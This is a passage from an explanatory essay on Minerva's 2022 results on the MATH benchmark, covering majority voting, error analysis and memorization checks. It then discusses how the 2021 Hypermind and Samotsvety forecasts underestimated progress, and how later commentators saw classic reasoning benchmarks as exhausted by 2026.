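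The last ingredient was majority voting. The largest model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, the smaller ones wrote 256, and the team took the most common final answer. If 30 percent of a model's solutions reach the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10 percent, the vote gives the right answer even though most of the solutions are wrong. Voting does not help when the model keeps making the same mistake. The table shows the scores on MATH:

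| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Technical training added 24.8 percentage points to the largest model's score, and voting added another 16.7. Technical training also enabled the smallest Minerva, using a single solution, to outscore the largest PaLM, which had more than 60 times as many parameters. The largest Minerva received much less technical training than the smaller ones, so the table probably understates the benefit of size.

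All these models wrote out their steps, so the table does not show how much that helped. The length-generalization study Misra co-wrote suggests that writing out steps, combined with worked examples in the prompt, can help large models a great deal.

The Minerva team looked at 201 problems that the middle-sized model solved and the smallest did not. The smallest model reasoned incorrectly in 82 of them, miscalculated in 70, misunderstood the question in 22, and used an incorrect fact in 16.

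The model could also reach a right answer through bad reasoning. In a sample of the middle-sized model's solutions, the team estimated that 8 percent of correct answers were reached this way, rising to 30 percent at the hardest level. If the 8 percent average also applied to the largest model's majority answers, that model would have solved about 46 percent of the problems properly.

None of this is evidence of grokking, which researchers can detect only by following a model through its training, because Lewkowycz and colleagues compared finished models. The largest had trained on 26 billion tokens, so its training did not cover the whole technical data set once, let alone repeatedly.

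The team looked for memorization and found little. They searched the mathematical web pages for 100 problems that the middle-sized model had solved with the most agreement, and found none. Changing the wording or numbers of 20 solved problems did not consistently reduce accuracy. These checks are evidence of ordinary generalization, but they don't show whether it came late.

### The forecasts of 2021

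In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created MATH, published forecasts he had commissioned for four AI benchmarks. The best published score on MATH was then 6.9 percent. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, 21 percent a year later, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how much progress they expected, and wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that got more than half the questions right.

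Google published Minerva's 50.3 percent on June 30, 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge, was also higher than forecast, at 67.5 percent against 57.1. Both results were outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. The other two results were within the intervals, with video recognition slightly above its forecast (75.3 percent against 73.0) and resistance to deliberately misleading images below its forecast (66.6 against 70.4). Steinhardt later gave a talk titled *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

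The MATH forecast was too low partly because its starting point was misleading. The 6.9 percent came from GPT-2, a small and already old model, and few people had tried the benchmark. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the latest model that OpenAI offered to the public, it scored 19.1 percent with one solution per problem, which was above the forecast.

MATH's creators had noted that scores rose slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better methods. They were right about size, since PaLM gained only 7.3 points between its smallest and largest versions. But the better methods arrived within a year, and they worked well together. With so little evidence, the forecasters should have allowed for a wider range of outcomes. A similar jump had already happened on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent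 within about a year.

Weak incentives and software limits may have contributed to the Hypermind error. The prize money came to about $20 per participant for each question, and the software limited how much uncertainty people could express. These cannot be the whole explanation, because Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected group, about $2,500 for a forecast without such limits, and Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of what that group expected for 2026. The size of the Hypermind error also depended on timing, because Minerva would have missed the deadline if Google had published it a day later.

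The miss prompted Steinhardt to register his own predictions for MATH and MMLU in July 2022 because, according to *AI forecasting two years in*, he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* took Minerva as the new starting point and noted that further gains from size alone would be relatively expensive.

Researchers can no longer learn much about the best models from competition problems of this kind. In May 2026, in a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham declared classic reasoning benchmarks finished. He argued that new ones must give up at least one familiar feature, such as short tasks, easy grading or questions on which human experts still do better. AI systems now prove new theorems, and forecasters have again been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* discusses its author's January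 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. About five months before the year's end, after AI had proved dozens of specialized theorems, the author decided the prediction had failed, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous.
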